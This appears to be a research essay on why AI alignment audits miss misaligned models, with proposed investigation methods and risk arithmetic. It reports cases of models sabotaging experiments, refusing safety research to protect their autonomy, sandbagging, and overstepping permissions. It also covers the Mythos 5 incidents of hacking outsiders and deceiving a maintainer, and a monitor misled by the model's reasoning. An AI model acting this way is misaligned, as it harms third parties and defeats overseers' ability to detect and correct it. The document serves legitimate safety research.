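OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats the problem as one of external validity, or whether a test result holds outside the test. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and internal use.

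For an audit to miss misalignment this way, the model must recognise the test and behave better as a result. Some experiments have found this effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, where a model that had almost never misbehaved in tests misbehaved more after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with test recognition.

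*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the task began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

In contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse on decisions in safety tests than on comparable decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong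 objective made them substantially worse. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were the ones that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added says that the benchmark measures "agent behaviour", which nearly names the objective. Perhaps a model behaves better when it knows what the auditors want to see, while a model that only suspects a test may guess wrong and look worse than it is. Some of its misbehaviour may even be a performance, as the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, more than any other model, and covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12. It also did so in 4 of the 8 runs where it mentioned no test, so mentioning a test made little visible difference to how often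 it sabotaged the experiment.

Counting a model's remarks about testing is therefore a poor way to estimate how much its recognition of the test contributed to a miss, and a lack of such remarks doesn't show that recognition played no part. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of cases late in its capability training and in 2.7% of cases at deployment. Its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

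### Evidence that got lost

In the saboteur study at Anthropic, the auditing agent correctly flagged individual transcripts, but then averaged its results, which hid them. A reader can also explain evidence away. When peralice first ran a set of cheating tests on Fable 5.2, the model seemed almost unbelievably honest. An automated grader had marked some runs as cheating, but on a quick reading the model's account of its work was so reasonable that peralice blamed the flags on bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solutions did.

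It is easy to dismiss a real flag by mistake because dismissing a flag is often correct. Souly and colleagues used an automated grader that flagged some runs as sabotage. They reviewed only a subset of the flags by hand, and all of those were false positives. A reviewer who has just dismissed many false flags is probably less careful with the next one.

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Redwood Research's post reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions mention it and describe the type. A persuasive write-up sometimes misled even a reviewer that had been told to look for the type of cheating present. Shenoy and colleagues likewise found that auditors struggled to catch sabotage in records of AI safety research.

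Evidence can also disappear before the audit begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then stop being visible, so that the released checkpoint shows no trace of behaviour testers could have detected earlier.

### Evidence that reviewers accepted

An auditor may see the relevant behaviour, describe it accurately and still clear the model. Souly and colleagues reported that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, objecting, for example, to work that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to their own training. Most developers would much prefer an open refusal to sabotage. But if one of these models later confessed to a goal of protecting its autonomy, the refusals would look like early evidence of that goal.

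The laboratory scenario was similarly ambiguous. Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but they told the team what they had done. A reviewer could reasonably see this as excessive concern for a good cause, or as a sign that the model puts its own judgement above its instructions.

Accepting evidence is therefore not always careless. It is a miss only if the behaviour came from the trait the model confessed to, and the same behaviour in an aligned model would have deserved the same verdict.

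### Investigating a confessed model

With a confessed model, the developer can test these explanations because they know what the audit should have found. The table shows, for each explanation, what to expect if it was the main reason for the miss.

| Main reason for the miss | Repeating the original audit many times | Same tasks with fewer signs of a test | Rereading the original transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
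| Untested situation | Clean every time | Still clean | No misbehaviour |
| Rare behaviour | Caught occasionally | Caught about as often | No misbehaviour |
| Test recognition | Clean almost every time | Misbehaviour increases | No misbehaviour, perhaps remarks about tests |
| Lost evidence | Misbehaviour in transcripts, often missing from the report | Little change | Misbehaviour that the report left out |
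| Accepted evidence | Same findings, same verdict | Little change | Misbehaviour that reviewers had discussed |

These steps require the developer to have kept the scenarios, the reviewers' notes, and the exact versions of the auditing agent and judge model, with their instructions, as well as the checkpoint, transcripts and verdict. If only a newer auditing agent is available and it catches the misalignment on the second attempt, the developer can't tell whether the first audit missed it by chance or the newer agent is better.

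The records should include abandoned versions of conversations. When a model refuses or mentions being tested, an auditing agent can rewind the conversation and try again. Souly and colleagues therefore counted remarks about testing in the last version of each conversation, in any version, and as an average over all versions. A developer that kept only the last version would have lost much of the evidence that the model recognized it was being tested.

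Checkpoints from earlier in training are also worth keeping. If one of them shows the confessed trait openly and the audited one does not, the evidence disappeared in the training between them. The developer still would not know whether that training had removed the trait or only its visible signs, but the confession and the tests that confirmed it make it more likely that only the signs were removed.

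### Repeating the audit blind

The developer can mix the audited checkpoint with several benign models and give them all to auditors who don't know that one has confessed. The benign models should closely resemble the audited checkpoint, as an earlier checkpoint without the trait would, or the auditors may pick it out by its style. The developer should run the first round with exactly the original audit's settings and repeat it many times.

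Repeating the audit on the confessed model and on benign models is the best way to find out whether the miss was bad luck. Suppose auditors flag the confessed model in 8 of 20 repetitions and the benign models almost never. The audit had roughly a 40% chance of catching this model and happened to fail. If the auditors never flag it in 20 repetitions, the chance of catching it was probably below 14%, and something more systematic went wrong. If they flag it 8 times and the benign models 7 times, the audit barely distinguishes between them.

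Getting a clean result again doesn't show which systematic problem caused the audit to miss, because the result would be the same if the audit never tested the relevant situation, the model recognised the test, or the judge always misread the same evidence.

The developer can also stop an original transcript just before an important decision and let the audited checkpoint continue from there several hundred times. If it misbehaves in 3 of 300 continuations, the audit had created the right situation and the behaviour was rare in it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a weakness of related tests, in which researchers write a model's earlier turns. These tests may not be valid if the model notices. The model wrote most of its own turns in an audit transcript, so the problem should be smaller, but the developer should leave out transcripts in which the auditing agent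 inserted words into the model's turns.

### Varying how realistic the scenarios look

To measure how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, the developer has to vary the cues that reveal a test while keeping the task the same. It could run the safety projects from the confession in a crude simulation, in one as careful as Souly and colleagues', and in a copy of the company's real working environment. In each, it could also add a sentence naming what the test measures, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or suppress the internal activity associated with recognition. The benign models should go through the same versions, because a more realistic scenario may also be longer or harder and lead any model to make more mistakes.

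If the confessed model misbehaves more as the signs of a test disappear, and the benign models do not, the audit probably missed the misalignment partly because the model recognized the test. A sharp drop in misbehavior when the developer names the objective would support this, although the sentence naming it may simply act as an instruction to behave. Suppressing internal activity has a similar drawback, since it may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

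If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. Recognition may have played no part, or the model may have recognised every version as a test. The models in Souly and colleagues' study could still recognise sabotage scenarios as tests when asked. The developer can learn more by finding the confessed behaviour in its logs of real use. If those logs show the model weakening code on real safety projects, the developer can recreate the projects in a simulation, change one detail at a time, and see when the behaviour stops. If it stops when invented messages replace a real colleague's, the model was probably reacting to signs of a test. If it stops when the project gets shorter, the audit probably missed the behaviour because it lacked long projects.

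In its summary of the same work, UK AISI says a key next step is methods that search for failures while keeping scenarios realistic. A confessed model would be a useful test of such methods because it would have a known failure for them to find.

### Rereading the original transcripts

Rereading the audit transcripts can establish whether they contained evidence of the misalignment. A blind review, which mixes the confessed model's transcripts with those of benign models, works best if new readers go through everything twice, first with the original reviewers' instructions and then with a description of the confessed behaviour.

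If readers find misbehaviour without the description, it was available to the original auditors, who either never saw it or saw it and accepted it. The reviewers' notes should show which. If readers find it only with the description, it was in the files but hard to recognise, and reviewers need better instructions. If they find nothing either way, the evidence probably never existed, and the repeated audits and varied scenarios are needed to find out why.

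The benign transcripts guard against hindsight bias. Suppose readers who have the description flag 30 of the confessed model's 2,100 transcripts and 25 of a benign model's. Most of the 30 are probably ordinary bugs that look sinister to readers who know what to look for. If they instead flag 30 and 2, the developer can be fairly confident that the audit contained real evidence. The comparison gives strong evidence about what the transcripts contained, but much weaker evidence about what the model was trying to do.

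### Asking the model

A confessed model may be able to point out situations in which it would behave differently. Direct, specific questions seem to work best. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted its sabotage in the simulated laboratory only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any changes. According to the Redwood Research post, Opus 4.5 typically claimed to have finished a task, then admitted at once that it had not when asked whether it had completed all the instructions.

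Those models could look back at what they had just done. The confessed model has no memory of its audit. It can only read the old transcripts, as anyone else could, or predict its own behaviour, which models do badly. The developer should treat its answers as suggestions and test them. For example, the developer could ask the model to choose, from a list of 100 scenarios, the ten in which it would be most likely to weaken its code. If the model does so in seven of those ten but in only one of ten chosen at random, its advice is useful, whatever its reasons for giving it.

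The model's answers help most with untested situations, because the developer can check whether the audit contained anything like what the model describes. They can also suggest which details made a test recognisable as one. They are of little use for rare behaviour, since a model that does something once in a hundred times may be unable to predict when it will. The developer should also ask a benign model the same questions, because it may produce a plausible list too.

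The model's answers should come last, after the blind audits and the first rereading. Once auditors know which scenarios the model has pointed to, they can no longer show whether the original audit could have found the problem without help. For the same reason, the people who question the model should not also reread its transcripts.

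## Real models whose misbehaviour the audits had not caught

No model has confessed yet, so nobody has run that investigation on one. The closest real example is Claude Mythos 5, which attacked outside computer systems and a software developer during cybersecurity tests in 2026, although its pre-release audit had found little wrong. Anthropic and UK AISI each replayed the model's actions, questioned it, changed the evidence it saw, and built tests that would have exposed the behaviour earlier.

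### What the audit had found

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. The system card described Mythos 5's behaviour in alignment tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. The card's summary first gave the alignment risk as "low", but on 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Anthropic published this clean result before anyone knew of the incidents.

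Outside testing added little about alignment. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to judge whether the model could automate AI research. METR noticed that it sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, but this was a finding about ability rather than alignment.

### The incidents

Anthropic measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models run without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to show what they can do. In one set of exercises, built by an outside partner, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reported in a September alignment assessment that four Claude models attacked systems unrelated to the exercise in seven runs, each lasting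 about 10 to 34 hours.

Mythos 5's run was the most serious. The model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The repository's operators removed the software within an hour.

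The other three models behaved differently enough that a single explanation would not fit them all.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What happened when it met signs to the contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | It usually carried on |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | It stopped on recognising a real company, but in replays from that point it backed off only 5.5% of the time |
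| Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | It carried on when shown more proof that the company was real, and mostly stopped when shown that it had no permission |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It hardly considered the question, but tried eight times to give up the task, which a faulty setting prevented |

Anthropic found these incidents by searching old records, starting in July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the January attack by the early Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad.

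So a record of a Claude model attacking strangers had existed for about seven months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

UK AISI found a separate incident in July, during its cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then its standard practice. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that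 a person rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. Across all the models, it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5. UK AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, but told The Record and others that it occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents, on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation.

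If that account had been correct, the audit would not have missed anything. A model that honestly mistakes a real system for a simulated one has poor information, and whoever left the connection open is at fault. Anthropic withdrew the account in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said, and that the model's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real.

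Several experiments led to this change. In the first, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence as coming from a real system in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but rarely did so while working on the task.

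The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said yes in up to about 88% of its answers. This had fallen to roughly 15% a few hundred actions in, and was close to zero by the time it published the harmful software, though almost nothing in the evidence justified the change.

Next, they edited the record to make the environment look more real and let the model continue. At one decision point, this raised the share of replies in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack about 45% of the time either way. It stopped pursuing the original plan only when told bluntly that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

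Its answers to questions were inconsistent too. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that nobody supervising the test would read them, and in 13% otherwise.

This is strong evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief did not control its behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model was lying. Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that it knew it was misleading anyone. Tools that translate its internal activity into words found signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning called it simulated. These tools can invent explanations, however, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for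 a model to hold a belief.

This case is nearly the reverse of a confession, because the model's statements suggested it was not misaligned, and Anthropic at first accepted them. The experiments that changed Anthropic's mind would work equally well on a model that said it was misaligned, because they measure whether a model's behaviour matches what it says about itself.

### Why the audit gave no warning

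Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning and identified the gap in them. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Each feature is fairly ordinary alone, but together they gave the model a reason to look beyond the exercise and an excuse for what it did there.

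Of the five reasons for a miss, this case fits the untested situation, but that was probably not the only reason. Anthropic says that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults. In one business simulation, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then rationalized doing it. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so testing had already found a small example of the reasoning later used to justify an attack, and reviewers had accepted it.

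Flaws in training may also have contributed. Anthropic suspects that training tasks that reward cheating, or can't be solved without it, are a large cause of misalignment. Its automated monitors flag such tasks for people to review, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems ranging from broken instructions to exploitable scoring.

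Anthropic also had a chance to choose a different model. While training Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few tasks designed to teach a model when to stop. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had doubts about these tasks, including weak evidence that they made the model lazy, so it trained two versions:

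- Version one included the tasks.
- Version two left them out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions.

Version two scored slightly worse on the alignment evaluations. The drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the model still scored about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Staff found version two much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake.

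A difference within normal variation can still be real. Suppose that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that leaving out the tasks lowers the average score by 3 points. A developer that trains each version once and applies the usual 5% significance test will detect the drop only about 10% of the time. Anthropic also knew that it had removed training meant to teach the model to accept limits, which is a reason to take a small drop in alignment scores more seriously than the same drop after an unrelated change.

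The evaluations of the time also did not target biased reasoning, which Anthropic says it had not been tracking closely until it analysed the incidents. It has since built 12 scenarios that elicit biased reasoning, and it scores models on them from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Anthropic took a checkpoint saved midway through Mythos 5's training, which averaged about 5.2, and trained a copy of it on a broader set of tasks that teach appropriate limits. The copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had expanded the tasks by then, so the copy is not version one and the experiment does not measure the exact effect of the original choice, but it does show that this kind of training changes the trait.

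### Rebuilding the situation

Anthropic then added the missing situation to its audit. Its auditing agent gave each model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task on a realistic simulated internet. The task's only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

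Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of runs. The pre-release audit had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable, and they may have been in the situations it covered. In this situation, one model was twice as likely as the other to do something severely harmful.

A few runs would have been enough to find the behaviour, since at a rate of 82% the chance of seeing no severe action in three independent runs is 0.18³, or about 0.6%. But somebody would first have had to think of the scenario, and the reviewers would then have had to take the result seriously.

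The second part might have been harder than it sounds. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. A reviewer reading these transcripts before the incidents would have known that the environment was simulated, so the model's excuse was correct. The reviewer could easily have concluded that the model would behave better with real people.

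The incidents make that conclusion hard to defend, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse about real systems. UK AISI's researchers now recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it knows the setting is simulated.

Anthropic treats the percentages with caution. The auditing agent tries to bring out misbehaviour, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear permissions. The 2-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too small to rank them.

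The fault also appeared outside cybersecurity. In a second set of scenarios, about ordinary software and data work, models could finish the task only by probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried it in 70%.

### A monitor that the reasoning persuaded

Anthropic also asked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents if it had covered them. One of its monitors reviews records of a model's work afterwards, using a copy of Opus 4.8 instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter. When Anthropic gave this monitor the full Mythos 5 record, including the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the chain of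 thought and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The monitor had wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. Anthropic made the same mistake from the same evidence in its first account in July.

However, hiding the reasoning from a monitor can also make it miss misbehaviour. The monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, actions or results in that record. For Opus 4.7, it flagged about half of the actions during the attack. A developer that can afford it should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any large disagreement. The same comparison would be worth making on a confessed model's audit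 transcripts. If the judge model scores them as much worse without the reasoning, the confessed model's explanations probably helped it pass.

Other safeguards would have done better. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic tested, and a new monitor that blocks escapes from test environments reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic built that monitor after the incidents, so its success is partly due to hindsight. It also blocks particular actions and does not assess whether a model is aligned.

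### The UK investigation

UK AISI examined its own incident separately, although it shared transcripts and findings with Anthropic. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the summary the model wrote of its progress when its working memory filled up. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue in a simulation, and in others they asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

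After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. It continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so its size depends partly on how the question is worded.

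The researchers also collected 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. If low ability had caused these mistakes, some would probably have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

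To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Tried to deliver malicious code, UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

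Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both tests. The results differ on whether the newer models still have a serious problem, mostly, it seems, because the thresholds are different. Anthropic counts creating a fake identity as severe, while the UK AISI column includes only the last stage of an attack. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its UK AISI runs. It ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further in a longer test.

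The two organisations differ more over why the newer models did better. Anthropic suspects improved training and cites its experiment with the saved checkpoint as support. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate better alignment from better test recognition. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement, but Anthropic is also cautious about how far its results apply outside simulations. Its checkpoint experiment can't settle the question, because it also used simulated audits, and the extra training might have made the model better at recognising them.

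They also differ on where the faulty reasoning comes from. UK AISI, which had no access to the training process, hypothesises that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic, which did have access, found milder versions of the reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it found no definite cause. Its measurements are evidence against a simple version of the UK hypothesis, in which every stage of training strengthens the habit, but they don't rule out that the habit formed early and later training failed to remove it.

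A third difference may come only from where each team placed its text. In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original attack, while in UK AISI's, 16 additions were not. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result the model had seen, and UK AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came last and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seems to outweigh information it received even slightly earlier.

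METR is due to provide a third account. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it does not replace an investigation of the incidents.

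### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI had also published notices on three incidents and nine further misalignment reports by September 2026, according to the references that Järviniemi and colleagues list. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack and tested eight of its released models in it. None of them carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring did so in 38% of runs. This makes the released models' results more informative, because it shows that the test can bring out the behaviour in a model inclined to it.

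Two subtler cases are more useful for thinking about audits. In one, GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on safety research, satisfying about 10% of the items on a grading rubric, against 16% in the comparison. Researchers noticed the difference, but monitors did not flag it.

Monitors would struggle to catch this because they usually look for a bad action in a transcript, and mediocre research may not contain one. The shortfall appears only when someone compares many pieces of work. Even if every rubric item were independent, a test would need about 490 items on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Items from the same project are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

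The shortfall alone does not establish a motive. The model might have been holding back, but it might also have been less capable at this kind of research or had less practice at it in training. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could vary the model's incentives, as in the o3 experiments, and also give it the same technical problem twice, once described as safety research and once described neutrally.

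In the second case, OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour of an internal model that ran for long periods. Run length seems to have mattered for Mythos 5 too, since it became less willing to admit possible harm over hundreds of actions. An audit of short sessions would have tested the model only while it still gave sensible answers. Anthropic is now adapting its evaluations to cover runs of thousands of turns. These will be slow and expensive, so auditors will be able to run fewer of them, which will make rare behaviour harder to find.

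GPT-6 Astra also provides an example of a test that worked. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in the 100 simulated challenges, the model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. This is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model also wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Still, evaluators who knew what to look for found the behaviour before the model's public release.

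Outside testers need access to a model to find misbehaviour that its audits missed. According to eWeek, Anthropic kept its newest Claude model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing after the incidents, so the organisation that had found some of Mythos 5's worst behaviour could not check its successor before release.

### How far the cases resemble a confession

None of these models volunteered that it had aims its developer would object to. Opus 4.7 came closest to an admission. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to attack the real company, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It admitted to an act in answer to a pointed question, which does not show what the model wants.

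The faults also differ in kind. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. In UK AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger to finish a task, whereas a schemer would deceive its developer. A search like Anthropic's could miss a well-hidden goal, but there is no particular reason to suppose that the models had one, because the desire to finish the task explains what they did.

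The Mythos 5 case, though, is in some ways better evidence that an audit was wrong than a confession would be. Nobody has to decide whether the model is telling the truth, because the records show what it did. Anthropic had evaluated the same version that it released, and its verdict was already in writing. The weak point is whether Anthropic had claimed to test for this, since the audit looked for recklessness but not in this situation. Its findings about the situations it did cover may have been correct, but they did not justify the written judgement that the risk was "very low".

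These cases can't be used to estimate how often audits miss misbehaviour. Four Claude models were involved, but they share a developer, much of their training, an evaluation partner and a configuration error, so they don't count as four independent misses. Anthropic's search for other cases was also narrow. Its first stage checked 481 million transcripts, but only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A model that quietly sabotaged research inside the company would probably have left no such signs, so the search would have missed it.

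The rate of misbehaviour also varied greatly with the situation. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among about 141,000 in which a model might have had internet access. UK AISI found ten among 122. Most of the 141,000 probably never reached the internet, so the two figures measure different things, but an outsider who had seen only the first would not have known that the second was possible.

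A hidden goal would probably be harder to catch than what Mythos 5 did. Once auditors had built the right situation, Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs, seldom suspected an alignment test, and did not try to hide its behaviour from Anthropic, so adding the missing scenario was an effective fix. A model protecting its aims might behave perfectly in the new scenario as soon as it recognised it as a test. On the other hand, a broad hidden goal might be easier to catch because it could affect many kinds of work, while Mythos 5's worst behaviour needed an unusual combination of circumstances. But this would help only if the model acted on its goal often and carelessly enough for someone to notice.

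GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research is the least dramatic of these cases, but it may be the best guide to the evidence behind a real confession. If a model admitted to holding back on safety work, its developer would probably look back and find a similar record of slightly worse results than expected, no flagged transcripts, and several innocent explanations that had seemed good enough at the time.

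## How much to discount clean results for other models

A developer whose audit missed one misaligned model will have other models that passed the same audit, some of them in wide use. How much to discount their clean results depends on how often the audit misses misaligned models, and on whether the cause of this miss would also make it miss misalignment in the others.

### The chance that a cleared model is misaligned

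Let *p* now stand for the chance that a model is misaligned before anyone audits it, *s* for the audit's sensitivity, and *c* for the chance that an aligned model gets a clean result. A share *p*(1 − *s*) of all models is misaligned and passes anyway, and a share (1 − *p*)*c* is aligned and passes. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned:

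*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

Suppose that *p* = 10% and that *c* = 1, meaning the audit never raises a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 80%, the audit passes 2 misaligned models and 90 aligned ones out of every 100, so 2.2% of the cleared models are misaligned. An audit that had caught three planted saboteurs out of three would have an estimated sensitivity of 80%. One confirmed miss would lower that estimate to 67% and raise the chance that a cleared model is misaligned to 3.6%. At a sensitivity of zero, every model passes, so a clean result carries no information and the chance stays at 10%.

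The rise from 2.2% to 3.6% looks small for one model, but a developer with 20 cleared models would expect about 0.7 of them to be misaligned, up from about 0.4.

If aligned models always pass, losing trust in the audit can raise the chance that a cleared model is misaligned only as high as *p*, the chance before the audit. When *p* is 10%, even a worthless audit leaves the chance at 10%. Anyone who thinks it is higher must believe that misalignment was more common before the audit.

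False alarms also raise the chance that a cleared model is misaligned, because they remove aligned models from the group that passes. If the audit wrongly flags 30% of aligned models and still catches 80% of misaligned ones, 3.1% of cleared models are misaligned instead of 2.2%. The first phase of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game was an extreme case, in which the only model with a clean result was hiding its abilities.

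All these figures keep *p* at 10% to isolate the effect of losing trust in the audit. A confession may also raise *p*, since it shows that the developer's training can produce a misaligned model. If *p* rose to 20% while the sensitivity fell to 67%, the chance would be 7.7%.

### Whether the cause carries over

The 67% estimate comes from counting the miss as one case among several, and it applies equally to every other model. A developer can make a better estimate for another model if it has some idea whether that model shares the cause of the miss. Suppose sharing the cause cuts the audit's sensitivity on that model to 20%, and sensitivity otherwise stays at 80%. If the model is equally likely to share the cause or not, the average sensitivity is 50%, and the chance that the cleared model is misaligned is 5.3%.

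| Chance that the other model shares the cause | Average sensitivity | Chance that it is misaligned despite a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.2% |
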